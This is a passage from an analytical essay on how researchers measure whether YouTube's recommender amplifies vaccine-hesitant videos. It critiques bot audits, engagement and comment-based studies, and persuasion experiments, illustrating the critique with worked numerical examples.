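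In an invented example, Nora and Paul each watch 60 videos, and each time the sidebar offers 30, two of them vaccine-hesitant. A bot that picks at random will choose a hesitant video one time in 15, or four times in 60. Nora and Paul are more interested in such videos, and each watches 12. Without recommendations, Nora would still have found 12 through channels she already knows, while Paul would have searched once or twice and found three.

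| Hesitant videos out of 60 | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Actually watched | 12 | 12 |
| Watched by a recommendation-only bot | 4 | 4 |
| Would have watched without recommendations | 12 | 3 |
| Preference, by the bots' formula | 8 | 8 |
| Effect of the recommender | 0 | 9 |

The formula gives Nora and Paul the same result and makes the recommender look moderating for both, even though the recommender quadrupled Paul's hesitant viewing. It did so by recommending two such videos to him when he was already inclined to click on them. A bot without that inclination can't reproduce this effect. A positive preference score can therefore occur whether the recommender reflects a viewer's opinions or strongly amplifies them.

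The design still addresses a narrower criticism, that YouTube's suggestions are more extreme than its viewers' tastes. It also works very well for studying people who let autoplay run, since the "up next" bot does almost exactly the same thing.

The result is compatible with the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the bot experiment. Blind clicking led towards fringe items in the simulation, but that drift was measured from the clickers' own starting point. Hosseinmardi's bots were compared with far-right viewers, who choose far-right videos much more often than a random clicker would. A blind clicker can easily end up watching more fringe content than a centrist but much less than a far-right enthusiast.

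Some researchers have added the missing comparison group, bots that ignore recommendations, in audits of other platforms. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes a 2024 audit of Twitter in which some bots expanded their networks using the site's "Who to Follow" suggestions and others ignored them. The second group ended up in more homogeneous networks. Removing a recommender therefore doesn't always broaden what people see, though the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how people behave without recommendations.

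The baseline could also be an earlier version of the same recommender, one of the examples in Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable*. That would test whether YouTube's 2019 changes produced the moderate results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues think the changes may partly explain why their findings differ from earlier alarming accounts, but as far as they know, nobody can recreate the old YouTube.

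### What an average can hide

As in the panel studies, an average can hide harm to a small group. The overall estimate weights each type of viewer by how common it is, so a type that makes up 1% of viewers gets only 1% of the weight.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues guarded against part of this by reporting heavy far-right viewers separately, and the moderating effect was largest for those viewers. But critics worry most about people whose interest in far-right videos began with a recommendation, and only 32 of the histories were centrist. If the recommender drew one centrist in 100 toward the far right, a sample that small would probably miss it. Repeating each history reduces the noise in YouTube's responses but doesn't add people to the sample.

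Averages can hide effects on particular accounts, as the experiment with AI agents on X suggests. The researchers varied an account's age, gender or location while keeping its persona the same. Averaged over all the personas, the changes had almost no effect on the feed. For particular personas, though, they had statistically significant effects about twice as often as chance would produce, and in different directions.

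Bots also have no opinions to change. If Paul had followed "up next" for a month, his tastes might have shifted and he might have started searching for vaccine-hesitant videos himself, whereas the bot keeps to its rule. The experiment measured the slant of videos and not anyone's beliefs, so it can't fully support the headline of the Annenberg School for Communication's press release, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*.

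### Scoring whole channels

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video from a channel the same score, which they list as a limitation. The scores come from a numerical map of about 7.5 million channels, built partly from Reddit data. The scores matched existing lists of left-wing and right-wing channels reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 20% of the videos had no score. The main results exclude these videos, and the findings held when the researchers estimated the missing scores.

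For politics this is probably good enough to detect a large gap, since most political channels are fairly consistent, but it would miss a recommender that picked the angriest videos from mildly conservative channels. A score near zero is also ambiguous. Music videos presumably get one, as do sober news reports, so a bot that moved on to entertainment would count as having become more moderate. The researchers found that recommendations did not consistently favour popular videos, which makes a simple drift towards hits less likely, but they did not report how much of the moderation came from bots leaving politics altogether.

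### What a vaccine version would need

Repeating the experiment for vaccines would first require enough people who watch vaccine videos. Only 90 of the 87,988 Nielsen panelists were heavy viewers of far-right videos, and heavy viewers of vaccine-hesitant videos may be rarer still. One of Guess's 7,320 respondents opened 72 skeptical web pages. If heavy viewers of hesitant videos are about that common, the Nielsen panel would include 12 of them. This rough estimate is based on a single person, but it suggests that researchers would need a much larger panel or a targeted one, for instance of parents with young children.

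Another drawback of old histories is that bots can't play videos YouTube has deleted. The Nielsen records begin in October 2021, days after YouTube extended its ban to false claims about all approved vaccines, so they probably contain few of the videos that had alarmed critics. They would also be of little use for studying recommendations under YouTube's current, looser rules. The best remedy would be to recruit volunteers and run the bots on the same days the volunteers watch, which would also remove the time gap that weakens the political results. If the volunteers agreed, a browser extension could hide recommendations from a random half of them to provide the baseline that the bots lack.

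Someone would then have to label each video by stance. Scoring whole channels fails because vaccine videos are scattered among channels about other things. An interview show may host a vaccine opponent one week and a chef the next, and Jubilee put both sides into one video. The analysis should also count hesitant and favourable videos separately. If a hesitant video scores +1 and a favourable one −1, a viewer who watches one of each averages zero, the same as a viewer who watches two cooking videos.

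*MythTriage* (2025) shows that labelling individual health videos is feasible and worthwhile. It sorted YouTube videos on opioid addiction by whether they supported or opposed common myths, and followed recommendations five levels deep. Videos supporting the myths fell from 4.9% of recommendations at the first level to 0.3% at the fifth, mostly because the recommendations moved on to unrelated subjects. Among recommendations shown beside myth-supporting videos, however, the share that also supported myths rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. An average over all recommendations would have hidden this rise. Vaccine recommendations may well follow the same pattern, so a vaccine version of the bot experiment should report the recommendations that follow each vaccine-hesitant video as well as the overall slant.

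The method would need the most redesign for short-video feeds. Donated TikTok histories exist, and *AutoLike* (2025) describes an auditing tool that its developers ran on a real Android phone, so access is difficult but possible. Reproducing viewing times is harder. Hosseinmardi's bots halved every viewing time, which matters little for a 20-minute talk but would turn many completed views of short videos into skips. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that bots got increasingly relevant recommendations when they watched videos on their assigned topic for longer. The feed kept to broad topics such as China better than to narrow ones such as the South China Sea dispute. Vaccination is a fairly narrow topic, so the effect might be weaker there.

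The formula also loses its meaning on such a feed. On YouTube, some of the videos in a person's history came from searches, subscriptions or links on other sites. In a TikTok history, nearly all of them came from the recommender, and the person chose only how long to watch each one before swiping. A bot can't follow the feed neutrally either, because its watch time gives TikTok information whether it finishes every video or watches each for ten seconds. Researchers could still give several cloned accounts one mother's history and let each react differently to the same kinds of video. They would learn how much her swiping steers the feed, but not what she would have watched if TikTok had never shown her a video about vaccines.

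## Whether comments and likes reveal what people were shown

Likes, comments and view counts are public, unlike viewing histories, so researchers often use them to study vaccine videos. But a quarrelsome comment section may not show that the recommendation system brought the commenters there. The daily figures that Tizzani and Mejova collected for YouTube vaccine videos from November 2024 to May 2025 are good recent data for testing whether it does.

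### How the videos entered the sample

Every day, Tizzani and Mejova used YouTube's API to search for six words, including "vaccine", "novax" and "antivaxxer". They requested English-language videos published the day before, with the location set to the United States, sorted them by relevance and kept the first 500. They then dropped videos that had no transcript, ran for less than a minute or more than an hour, or barely mentioned vaccines. Only 8.3% of the 86,387 results remained, mostly because so many videos were very short. The study therefore leaves out Shorts, YouTube's short-video format.

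YouTube's ranking therefore affected which videos entered the sample. The 86,387 results average about 475 a day, close to the limit of 500, so on many days there were probably more matching videos than the program could collect. If the ranking still favoured expert sources in vaccine searches, as YouTube intended in 2019, a hesitant video may have needed a bigger channel or a keener audience than a hospital's video to reach the first 500. The hesitant videos in the sample would then be more popular than hesitant videos in general, and some of their lead in likes would come from the search ranking.

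The search tool also returns inconsistent results. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran identical searches on six subjects, such as Brexit and the Higgs boson, every five days from February to April 2025. After 12 weeks, some lists shared only 46% of their videos with the first list. Deletions can't explain this, because later lists also included videos absent from earlier ones. Shorter and better-liked videos appeared more consistently. The problem may be smaller in the vaccine study, which searched for the previous day's uploads by relevance, whereas Efstratiou searched for past events in date order. Still, running the same vaccine searches again in the same months would probably have returned a somewhat different set of videos.

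To label a video's stance, a program cut up to 20 excerpts of 100 words from its transcript, each around a search word. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini marked each excerpt as in favour of vaccination (+1), against it (−1) or neither (0), and the video's score was the average. A video with eight excerpts, three against and five neither, would score −0.375. Scores between −0.5 and 0 counted as "against" and scores of −0.5 or lower as "strongly against". Positive scores had matching categories.

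This gave 6,074 classified videos, of which 60% favoured vaccination, 23% opposed it and 16% scored exactly zero. The full collection held 7,213 videos. The stated reason for exclusions was missing data on channels or timing, but that accounts for only 302 of the 1,139 videos left out.

The model's labels matched the researchers' on 165 of 200 excerpts (82.5%). Nearly all the errors involved the "neither" label, and only four confused support with opposition. This accuracy is fairly good for excerpts, but the analysis depends on labels for whole videos. Averaging cancels out random mistakes but not one that recurs in every excerpt, as might happen with a sarcastic speaker or a doctor who reads out false claims before rebutting them. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a video that gives both sides equal time gets the same score as one that takes no position.

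### Likes, and how fast the views arrive

Videos strongly in favour of vaccination had a median of 135 views, three likes and no comments. Median views were 1,065 for videos strongly against vaccination and 2,051 for those mildly against it, with medians of 40 to 59 likes and 10 to 18 comments. Because videos with more views collect more likes, Tizzani and Mejova also divided likes by views. Hesitant videos had a median of 5.6 to 5.8 likes per 100 views, 2.8 to 2.9 times the median of 2.0 for strongly favourable ones.

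Their statistical model, which compared each group with neutral videos and allowed for the size and activity of the channel, found a far smaller difference. The odds that a viewer would like a strongly hesitant video were only 1.018 times the odds for a neutral one. If neutral videos got 4 likes per 100 views, strongly hesitant ones would get about 4.07. The choice of comparison group doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the model also puts strongly favourable videos within 1% of neutral ones. Both results show hesitant videos getting more likes per view, but they are hard to reconcile because the model's estimate of the gap is nowhere near threefold.

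The gap may have more to do with who posts the videos than with what the videos claim. In a subset of channels the researchers checked by hand, organizations such as news outlets and health bodies mostly posted favourable videos. Of the videos from individuals, 19% were strongly in favour and 25% strongly against. People probably press "like" more readily for a person they follow than for a clip from a local news station. The model adjusted for a channel's number of subscribers and videos, but not for whether the channel belonged to an individual or an organization.

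A high like rate is also weak evidence that viewers came through recommendations. Subscribers presumably like a channel's videos more often than strangers to whom YouTube suggests them, so heavy recommending could lower the rate. Likes are better evidence about what goes into the recommender. If the ranking gives weight to the probability of a like, that will raise the scores of vaccine-hesitant videos, though other signals or a penalty for borderline videos could cancel the advantage.

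Hesitant videos also gathered their audience sooner. Strongly hesitant videos typically reached 90% of their views in 18 days, compared with 32 days for strongly favourable ones, which Tizzani and Mejova describe as 44% faster. After adjusting for total views, their model estimated that hesitant videos were 20% faster than neutral ones. The change of comparison group may explain much of the drop from 44% to 20%, because the model for likes gave the same 20% before any adjustment for total views.

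A short burst of views could mean that YouTube promoted a video heavily in its first days. It could also mean that subscribers watched at once and YouTube then recommended the video to few other people, as one would expect from its policy on borderline content. Videos from larger channels also reached the 90% mark sooner, which fits with subscribers supplying the early views. Favourable videos may keep gaining views for longer partly because parents find them through search when a child's vaccination is due.

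The study's abstract nevertheless concludes that hesitant content can dominate engagement on YouTube through "rapid early-stage amplification". The discussion section is more careful, stating that the researchers did not observe recommendations and so cannot identify the effects of YouTube's ranking. In the abstract, "amplification" seems to mean only that engagement grew quickly, which can happen on a site with no recommender.

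### Agreement and disagreement in the comments

For videos with at least ten comments, Tizzani and Mejova randomly sampled up to 50 comments per video and used the same language model to classify whether each agreed with the video's main claims. They checked 100 comments by hand. The model's label matched theirs on 73, confused agreement or disagreement with "neutral or unrelated" on 17, and mistook agreement for disagreement, or the reverse, on 10.

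Random reversals would make the gap between agreement and disagreement look smaller than it is. If 45% of the comments under a group of videos agree and 15% disagree, and the model reverses one in six of these labels, the measured shares will be 40% and 20%. Some of the errors weren't random, though. The researchers found that the model often misclassified the stance of a long transcript, and because it labeled a video's comments in one batch, such a mistake could reverse up to 50 labels together.

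According to the labels, comments under strongly hesitant videos agreed with the video about twice as often as they disagreed. Under strongly favourable videos, disagreement was more common. Tizzani and Mejova call the hesitant videos "echo chambers" and the favourable ones "battlegrounds", which suggests two different audiences. The contrast shrinks if one counts comments by their stance on vaccination, treating agreement with a hesitant video and disagreement with a favourable one as hesitant comments:

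| Video's stance | Comments that agree | Comments that disagree | Hesitant share of comments that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 24.4% | 35.9% | 60% |
| In favour | 27.8% | 31.7% | 53% |
| Against | 35.6% | 25.7% | 58% |
| Strongly against | 39.9% | 18.6% | 68% |

The last column is a rough calculation, since someone can disagree with a favourable video over, say, vaccine mandates. But it shows a hesitant majority in nearly every group, and the hesitant share varies by only 15 percentage points. The same mostly hesitant commenters could be spread across all the videos, agreeing with the hesitant ones and arguing with the favourable ones. The remaining 40% or so of comments in every group were neutral or unrelated.

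The results depend heavily on which comments a study samples. Wang and He (2022), in *Supporting Vaccination on TikTok During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, examined popular pro-vaccine TikTok videos in December 2021 and took the 200 most-liked comments on each. On average, 131 supported the video and 61 did not, a figure that seems to include neutral remarks. Tizzani and Mejova drew instead from the 1,000 most recent comments. The studies also differ in platform, year and videos, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Still, the most-liked comments will tend to express the audience's majority view, while a random draw gives a comment that other viewers ignored as much weight as any other.

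Creators also influence which comments remain, because YouTube lets them delete comments on their own videos. A vaccine-hesitant channel that deleted critical comments would look like an echo chamber no matter who watched its videos.

### The argument from comments to the recommender

Someone who moves from these comment sections to the claim that YouTube's recommender polarizes opinion about vaccines is relying on something like this argument:

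1. The labels correctly identify which side each video and comment takes.
2. The people who comment resemble the people who watch.
3. Watching the videos formed the commenters' views.
4. The viewers reached the videos through recommendations.
5. A neutral system would have shown them fewer such videos.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. The conclusion could still be true if a premise were false, but comments would no longer be evidence for it.

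### Labels and opinions

Even a perfect label records what a comment expresses, which may not be what its author thinks. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, using a large American survey, repeated from April 2020 onwards, in which some respondents had given their Twitter names. Five of the researchers read 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and COVID-19 vaccines, written by 1,129 of these respondents, and judged each author's stance. They then checked their judgments against the same person's survey answers.

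Tweets that looked anti-vaccine matched their writers' survey answers more than 90% of the time, excluding people whose answers put them in the middle. But about 30% of the people whose tweets looked pro-vaccine had said in the survey that they were extremely unlikely to get vaccinated. Many had probably changed their minds, since most of the vaccine tweets were about getting the injection. Changes of mind don't fully explain the mismatch, though, because across the four subjects, a person's survey answers at different times matched each other much better than they matched the person's tweets.

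The 30% figure would be lower in an ordinary sample. Joseph and colleagues deliberately picked similar numbers of people from each side, although 14% of respondents were anti-vaccine and 43% pro-vaccine. With those proportions and the same error rates, roughly 12% of the people who looked pro-vaccine would have given an anti-vaccine answer.

Joseph and colleagues also found that 44% of survey respondents were in the middle, meaning that they were somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely, or neither likely nor unlikely to get vaccinated. The researchers almost never recognised these people from their tweets, partly because most of the surveys came before vaccines were available and most of the tweets came afterwards. They conclude that people seem to tweet only once they have made up their minds. Tweets can therefore show almost no one in the middle even when nearly half the population is there.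 Comments may look polarized for the same reason, even if most viewers are undecided.

To establish the first premise, researchers would need to label a few hundred whole videos and their comments by hand, then use existing survey questions to ask some of the commenters what they think.

### How few viewers comment

Most people who use YouTube have probably commented at some point, but very few comment on any particular video. YouTube cites an Ipsos survey in which 85% of people in Generation Z had left a comment on an online video. *Investigating COVID-19 Vaccine Communication and Misinformation on TikTok* (van Kampen, Laski and colleagues, 2022) covers 102 of the most viewed English-language videos under the hashtag #covidvaccine in July 2021. The median hesitant video had 2.9 million plays and 6,253 comments, and the median favourable one had 1.6 million plays and 2,963 comments. That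 is about two comments per 1,000 plays for each group.

A small group of commenters could resemble the other viewers if people commented more or less at random, but some people comment far more than others. In a YouGov survey of American users, 51% of daily YouTube users said they watched but never posted. On TikTok, 62% of daily users posted or commented, so commenters there may be a slightly broader group.

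Some audiences comment much more than others. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, counted comments on far-right and mainstream media channels. The paper's text gives nearly one comment per five views for the "alt-right", a loose white supremacist movement, but its totals for 2018 imply about 2.6 per 100 views. The mainstream channels had about 0.5 per 100, so the alt-right audience commented more than five times as often per view. Part of that difference comes from a few people who comment repeatedly.

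If hesitant viewers are also more talkative than others, comments can't show how many of them there are. Take two invented versions of YouTube in which 3,000 people watch the same video:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant viewers | 600 (20%) | 1,000 (33%) |
| Other viewers | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Share of hesitant viewers who comment | 4% | 2.4% |
| Share of other viewers who comment | 1% | 1.2% |
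| Hesitant comments | 24 | 24 |
| Other comments | 24 | 24 |

Suppose a video has 3,000 views and 48 comments, half of them from vaccine-hesitant viewers. Those viewers could be a fifth of the audience and comment four times as often as the rest, or a third of the audience and comment twice as often. Analyzing the comments could not show which is true, even if every comment were labeled correctly.

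The general formula is:

hesitant share of viewers = s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

In Tizzani and Mejova's study, about 60% of the comments that took a side under videos strongly favourable to vaccines were hesitant. Among viewers who hold a view, 60% are hesitant if hesitant viewers comment as often as the others, 43% if they comment twice as often, and 27% if they comment four times as often. Nobody has measured how much more or less often hesitant viewers comment on vaccine videos.

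Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose YouTube changed its recommender so that the audience for vaccine videos went from version B to version A. The casual hesitant viewers would leave, and the committed ones, who comment more, would stay. Hesitant viewers would fall from a third of the audience to a fifth, but half of the comments would still express hesitancy, so a researcher who read only the comments would report that the change had no effect.

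Records that link commenting to viewing would show whether comments reveal what people were shown. A browser extension like the one Chen and colleagues used for political videos could record both what participants watch and when they comment. Without recruiting anyone, YouTube could compare the viewing histories of people who commented on a video with those of people who watched it without commenting.

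### Commenters who moved to more extreme channels

Even if commenters resembled viewers, they might have held their views before they watched anything. Joseph and colleagues' findings suggest that people often speak up after they have decided, so a hostile comment under a paediatrician's talk on measles may come from someone who already opposed vaccination. Whether watching videos changes opinions is a separate question, which experiments can answer better than comments can.

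A record of the same people's comments over several years might show their views changing, which a single comment section can't. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compiled such a record for political channels, collecting 72 million comments by almost six million accounts on 349 YouTube channels. They sorted the channels into four groups: mainstream media, the "Intellectual Dark Web" (academics and podcast hosts who discuss contentious subjects), the "alt-lite" (activists who flirt with white supremacist ideas but disown the label), and the alt-right. They treated the alt-right as the extreme and asked whether people who began by commenting on the milder groups' channels later commented on alt-right ones.

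Among people who in 2017 had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos, about 12% had commented on an alt-right video by 2018, compared with under 4% of people who had commented only on mainstream media channels in 2017. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had at first commented only on videos from the two milder groups.

The 12% covers only the people who commented again. Of the 1,251,674 people in the 2017 group, 619,501 did so, and 74,534 of those commented on alt-right videos. That is 6% of the whole group, and most of them commented on only one or two such videos. The true share who went on to watch alt-right videos could be higher or lower, since many viewers never comment and someone who stops commenting may still be watching.

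People also moved in the other direction. Of those who had commented only on alt-right channels in 2017 and commented again in 2018, about 30% commented on Intellectual Dark Web channels. This doesn't mean people were more drawn to the milder side, because the Intellectual Dark Web got four times as many comments that year and was easier to come across. In absolute numbers, far more people moved from the two milder groups to the alt-right than from the alt-right to the Intellectual Dark Web. But movement in both directions suggests that some of the apparent one-way shift is people sampling neighbouring channels while all of them were growing fast.

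Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treated a comment as a sign of approval. They checked this by reading 900 randomly chosen comments, and only five criticised the video. This assumption would fail badly for vaccines, since 36% of the comments under strongly favourable videos and 19% of those under strongly hesitant ones disagreed with the video. A vaccine version of the study would have to label whether each comment agrees with its video. It also couldn't use Tizzani and Mejova's processed data, because they removed the usernames to protect commenters' privacy.

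The study is decent evidence that a noticeable minority of commenters took up more extreme channels over time, but it doesn't show why, a limit the researchers acknowledge. A person might have followed a recommendation, a link from a friend, or a guest who appeared on both kinds of show. The researchers also collected recommendations, without personalization, between May and July 2019. A simulated user who started from an alt-lite channel and followed YouTube's suggested channels at random for five steps came across an alt-right channel about one time in 25. When the simulated user followed suggested videos instead, this happened about one time in 2,000. These recommendations were collected after YouTube's January 2019 changes, while the shift they might explain took place before.

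To establish the third premise for vaccines, researchers would need to survey people's views before they began watching and again afterwards, and know which videos they saw in between. Commenting histories cannot replace either survey, because a person may first comment years after forming an opinion.

### How viewers arrived, and what they would have seen otherwise

The fourth premise is hard to test without public data on how viewers reach a video. Van Kampen and colleagues could not tell whether the millions of plays in their sample came from TikTok's For You feed or from people who searched for the hashtag. This lack of data leaves some doubt even on TikTok, where the feed dominates, and much more on YouTube, where many viewers in the political panels reached fringe channels through subscriptions and outside links.

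Tizzani and Mejova lean towards thinking that vaccine-hesitant videos have a small, self-selected audience that gathers quickly. They infer this from the timing and could not check it, but if they are right, it counts against the fourth premise, because an audience that gathers on purpose doesn't need recommendations. They also cite evidence that links on Facebook led people to anti-vaccine videos on YouTube, and Facebook's ranking may have helped those links reach people.

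YouTube has the information to settle this, but it would need to report how many of each vaccine video's views came from the homepage, the sidebar, search, subscriptions and outside links, and preferably the same breakdown for the people who commented. Two testimonials with 2,000 views each could have identical public pages even if one got 1,500 of its views from subscribers and the other got 1,500 from the homepage.

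Knowing the route still wouldn't establish the fifth premise, because someone who watched a video from the homepage might otherwise have found it through search an hour later. The direction of the difference is also uncertain. Suppose YouTube had recommended hesitant videos less often than their like rates alone would justify, because its models marked many of them as borderline. The recommender would then be dampening those videos compared with a system that ranked purely by expected reactions, but the comments under the ones people still found would be just as hostile.

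Hesitant videos in the sample got more views per video and more likes per view, and a system built to predict reactions would probably favour them. That makes amplification plausible, but under DiResta's "asymmetry of passion", the behaviour of viewers and creators alone would produce the same view counts. An experiment that hid recommendations from randomly chosen viewers could distinguish between the two explanations, and comments would add little to it.

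### Viewers who leave no trace

A video can also reach people without drawing comments. In Tizzani and Mejova's sample, 52% of the strongly favourable videos and 27% of the strongly hesitant ones had no comments. Many of these videos also had few views, but a video can have thousands of views and very few comments.

Respondents to Joseph and colleagues' survey supplied 15,160 valid Twitter names, but only 52.4% of those accounts had ever posted a tweet. Only 1,338 people, about 9%, had posted anything the researchers could identify as about vaccines, during a pandemic in which vaccines were among the most discussed subjects in the country. The survey recorded opinions about vaccination from many of the people who never mentioned it on Twitter.

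People also stay silent about things they noticed and disliked. The British communications regulator Ofcom (2025) found that 49% of online adults said they had seen a false or misleading story on social media that year, and 13% of them shared it on their own profile to warn others. Some of the rest may have complained in a comment or reported the story, but a researcher who counted only these warnings would have missed most of the people who saw such a story.

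For vaccines, the silent viewers may matter more than the ones who argue. A mother with a newborn might see 15 vaccine-hesitant testimonials on her YouTube homepage over a winter, like none of them, and put off her daughter's first injection. If YouTube's recommendations led her to those videos, this is the harm critics have in mind, and the comments would not reveal it. A recommender could reach thousands of undecided parents like her while the comments under the same videos came from a few hundred people who had made up their minds long before.

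Ofcom reported in 2026 that 49% of British adults who use social media actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. If the same decline is happening among American users, the comments under vaccine videos will come from a shrinking and probably more committed part of the audience. Comment sections could then grow more one-sided or hostile every year even if YouTube's recommendations and most viewers' opinions stayed the same.

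Comments also disappear along with videos. During the six months, 243 of the videos in Tizzani and Mejova's collection became unavailable at some point, and YouTube attributed only six of these cases to broken rules. Uploaders had made 66 private, and 51 of those were favourable to vaccination. On TikTok, van Kampen and colleagues found that eight of their 102 videos had disappeared within five months, and all eight were favourable to vaccination. They suggest that some creators may have left the app or faced harassment, though eight videos are too few to show that favourable ones are more likely to disappear.

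## Whether recommended videos change opinion

Comment sections can't show whether a video changed anyone's mind, because many people comment only after they have decided. Researchers can test a video's effect by showing it to some people and not to others, but that alone doesn't establish that YouTube's recommender changes opinion. A testimonial might sway the average parent assigned to watch it, yet have no effect on parents who choose such videos at home, because they already agree with it. Even if it sways those parents, the recommender has changed their opinion only to the extent that they would have watched fewer such videos without it.

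Most experiments test how persuasive a message is. Few change the recommendations themselves, and the most thorough one for video concerns politics.

### Tilting the recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a site that looked and worked much like YouTube. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned about a week later to watch a video on that issue. The site then offered four more videos, and participants picked one, repeating this until they had watched as many as five videos in total. They could skip ahead after 30 seconds of each video. Afterwards they answered the questions again.

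The videos and the links between them came from YouTube's real recommendations, but the researchers controlled the mix. They randomly gave each participant either slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the other, or balanced lists, with two of each. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

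The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Picking at random from the slanted lists would also have produced a shift of about 12 points. The shift is that small because a viewer who picks a video from the other side then gets a list tilted that way. A random picker's chance of choosing a video from the starting side is 75% at the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%. The average is 62%, versus 50% for balanced lists.

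Participants chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by picking at random. Real viewers may therefore be guided less by taste than the users in Horta Ribeiro's simulation, at least on an unfamiliar site where thumbnails don't always reveal a video's side. Slanted recommendations also lengthened the sessions of moderates who started with a liberal video by 7.3 minutes in one experiment, and shortened those of moderates who started with a conservative video by 4.9 minutes in another. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

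Nearly all the effects of slanted lists on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from the third experiment, where, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would have detected a large immediate shift. The side of the first video slightly affected moderates who got slanted lists, which suggests that the design could detect persuasion.

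The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole hypothesis directly by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme. Moderates moved modestly toward the side they watched, but the escalating sequences had no more effect than the constant ones.

### What a 23-minute session leaves open

Each participant made at most four choices, so a gap of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video. The first three experiments therefore tested whether swapping a fraction of a video changes someone's opinion about gun control, and an effect would have been surprising. The fourth gave people a much stronger dose, but only in one session.

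Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, highly susceptible group. They found no sign that age, political interest, YouTube use or a college education made people more susceptible, though these may be the wrong traits to look at. YouTube's earlier recommendations, which the company has since changed, may also have radicalized people. The study's recommendation lists, unlike YouTube's, did not adapt to anyone's viewing history.

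The researchers considered studying vaccine skepticism but decided against it for ethical reasons. The omission matters because they suspect opinions may be easier to change on less prominent issues. A couple expecting their first child may never have thought much about the measles vaccine, while most American adults have heard the arguments about guns many times.

An experiment on the real YouTube had a similar result. Haroon and colleagues, whose work Liu's team summarizes, nudged more than 2,000 frequent users toward balanced news. The users watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

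### Showing people messages about vaccines

The experiment that most resembles watching a YouTube testimonial was reported in *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* (Kuru, Stecula and colleagues, 2021). During the 2019 measles outbreak, the researchers randomly assigned 2,345 Americans from a nationally representative panel to watch one of six videos edited from television news. In one, a mother said that her son had suffered severe side effects from the MMR vaccine and that she would not vaccinate her second child. Compared with a video about aspirin, her story did not change people's views of the vaccine or their willingness to encourage others to use it, but a video of Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, explaining the evidence on safety made people see the vaccine as less risky.

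This is good evidence that one such story doesn't easily turn the average adult against vaccination. There were inconsistent signs that seeing the mother first weakened the effect of Fauci's message. Her story also came with a reporter's questions, which a video on an anti-vaccination channel would probably leave out.

*Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (Till, 2025) tested a real YouTube video on 470 German-speaking participants. Some watched four minutes of an influencer claiming that medical science rests on lies, and others watched unrelated footage. The groups' attitudes to science hardly differed afterwards. But most participants already thought highly of science, and over half had degrees, so the trial provides little evidence about viewers who distrust doctors.

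Experiments with written posts and headlines have produced less consistent results. In September 2020, Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States five pieces of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Among those who had said they would "definitely" get vaccinated, intentions fell by about 6 percentage points relative to a control group, according to *Social Media Perspectives on a Future HIV Vaccine*. De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, doubt that figure because no vaccine was available yet, which made the decision hypothetical. Loomba's team also asked after every item whether it had made participants less inclined to get vaccinated, which may have suggested the answer.

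In their first experiment, de Saint Laurent's team showed 1,269 unvaccinated people three headlines and asked about several health habits to make the purpose less obvious. Including a false anti-vaccine headline did not change people's intentions. In a later experiment, repeating such headlines made them more believable but still did not change intentions. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reviews several experiments of this kind and concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

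Of these studies, only the one with the weakest design followed what viewers did next. Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, had 106 people in Switzerland watch a misleading German-language video of 11 or 12 minutes about COVID-19 vaccines and then search the web to check it. They asked participants about their attitudes before the video, after it and after the search.

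On a five-point scale, average belief that the vaccines prevent severe illness rose from 4.10 to 4.25 after the video and to 4.32 after the search. Among the 14 unvaccinated participants, belief fell after the video and recovered after the search. The searches took 17 minutes on average. Although many queries about vaccination were negative in tone, participants spent about three minutes on pages that favoured vaccination and one minute on pages that opposed it.

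The study had no control group, so the rise could have come from answering the same questions three times, and 14 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Participants also searched because the researchers told them to, and only about half reported a moderate or strong desire to look into the video's claims. If a larger study confirmed the pattern, it would matter because a video that makes supporters firmer and doubters more doubtful would polarize its audience while leaving the average almost unchanged. An experiment that reports only the average effect could miss this.

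### Multiplying persuasion by exposure

A story with a weak effect can still matter if enough people see it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used this idea to estimate how much Facebook posts had reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. For each story, they combined two quantities:

impact = (share of users who saw it) × (change in intention among those who saw it)

Suppose a hoax lowers its viewers' vaccination intentions by 2 percentage points but reaches only 1% of users. It lowers the average across all users by 0.02 points. A newspaper story that lowers its readers' intentions by 0.5 points and reaches 20% of users lowers that average by 0.1 points, five times as much.

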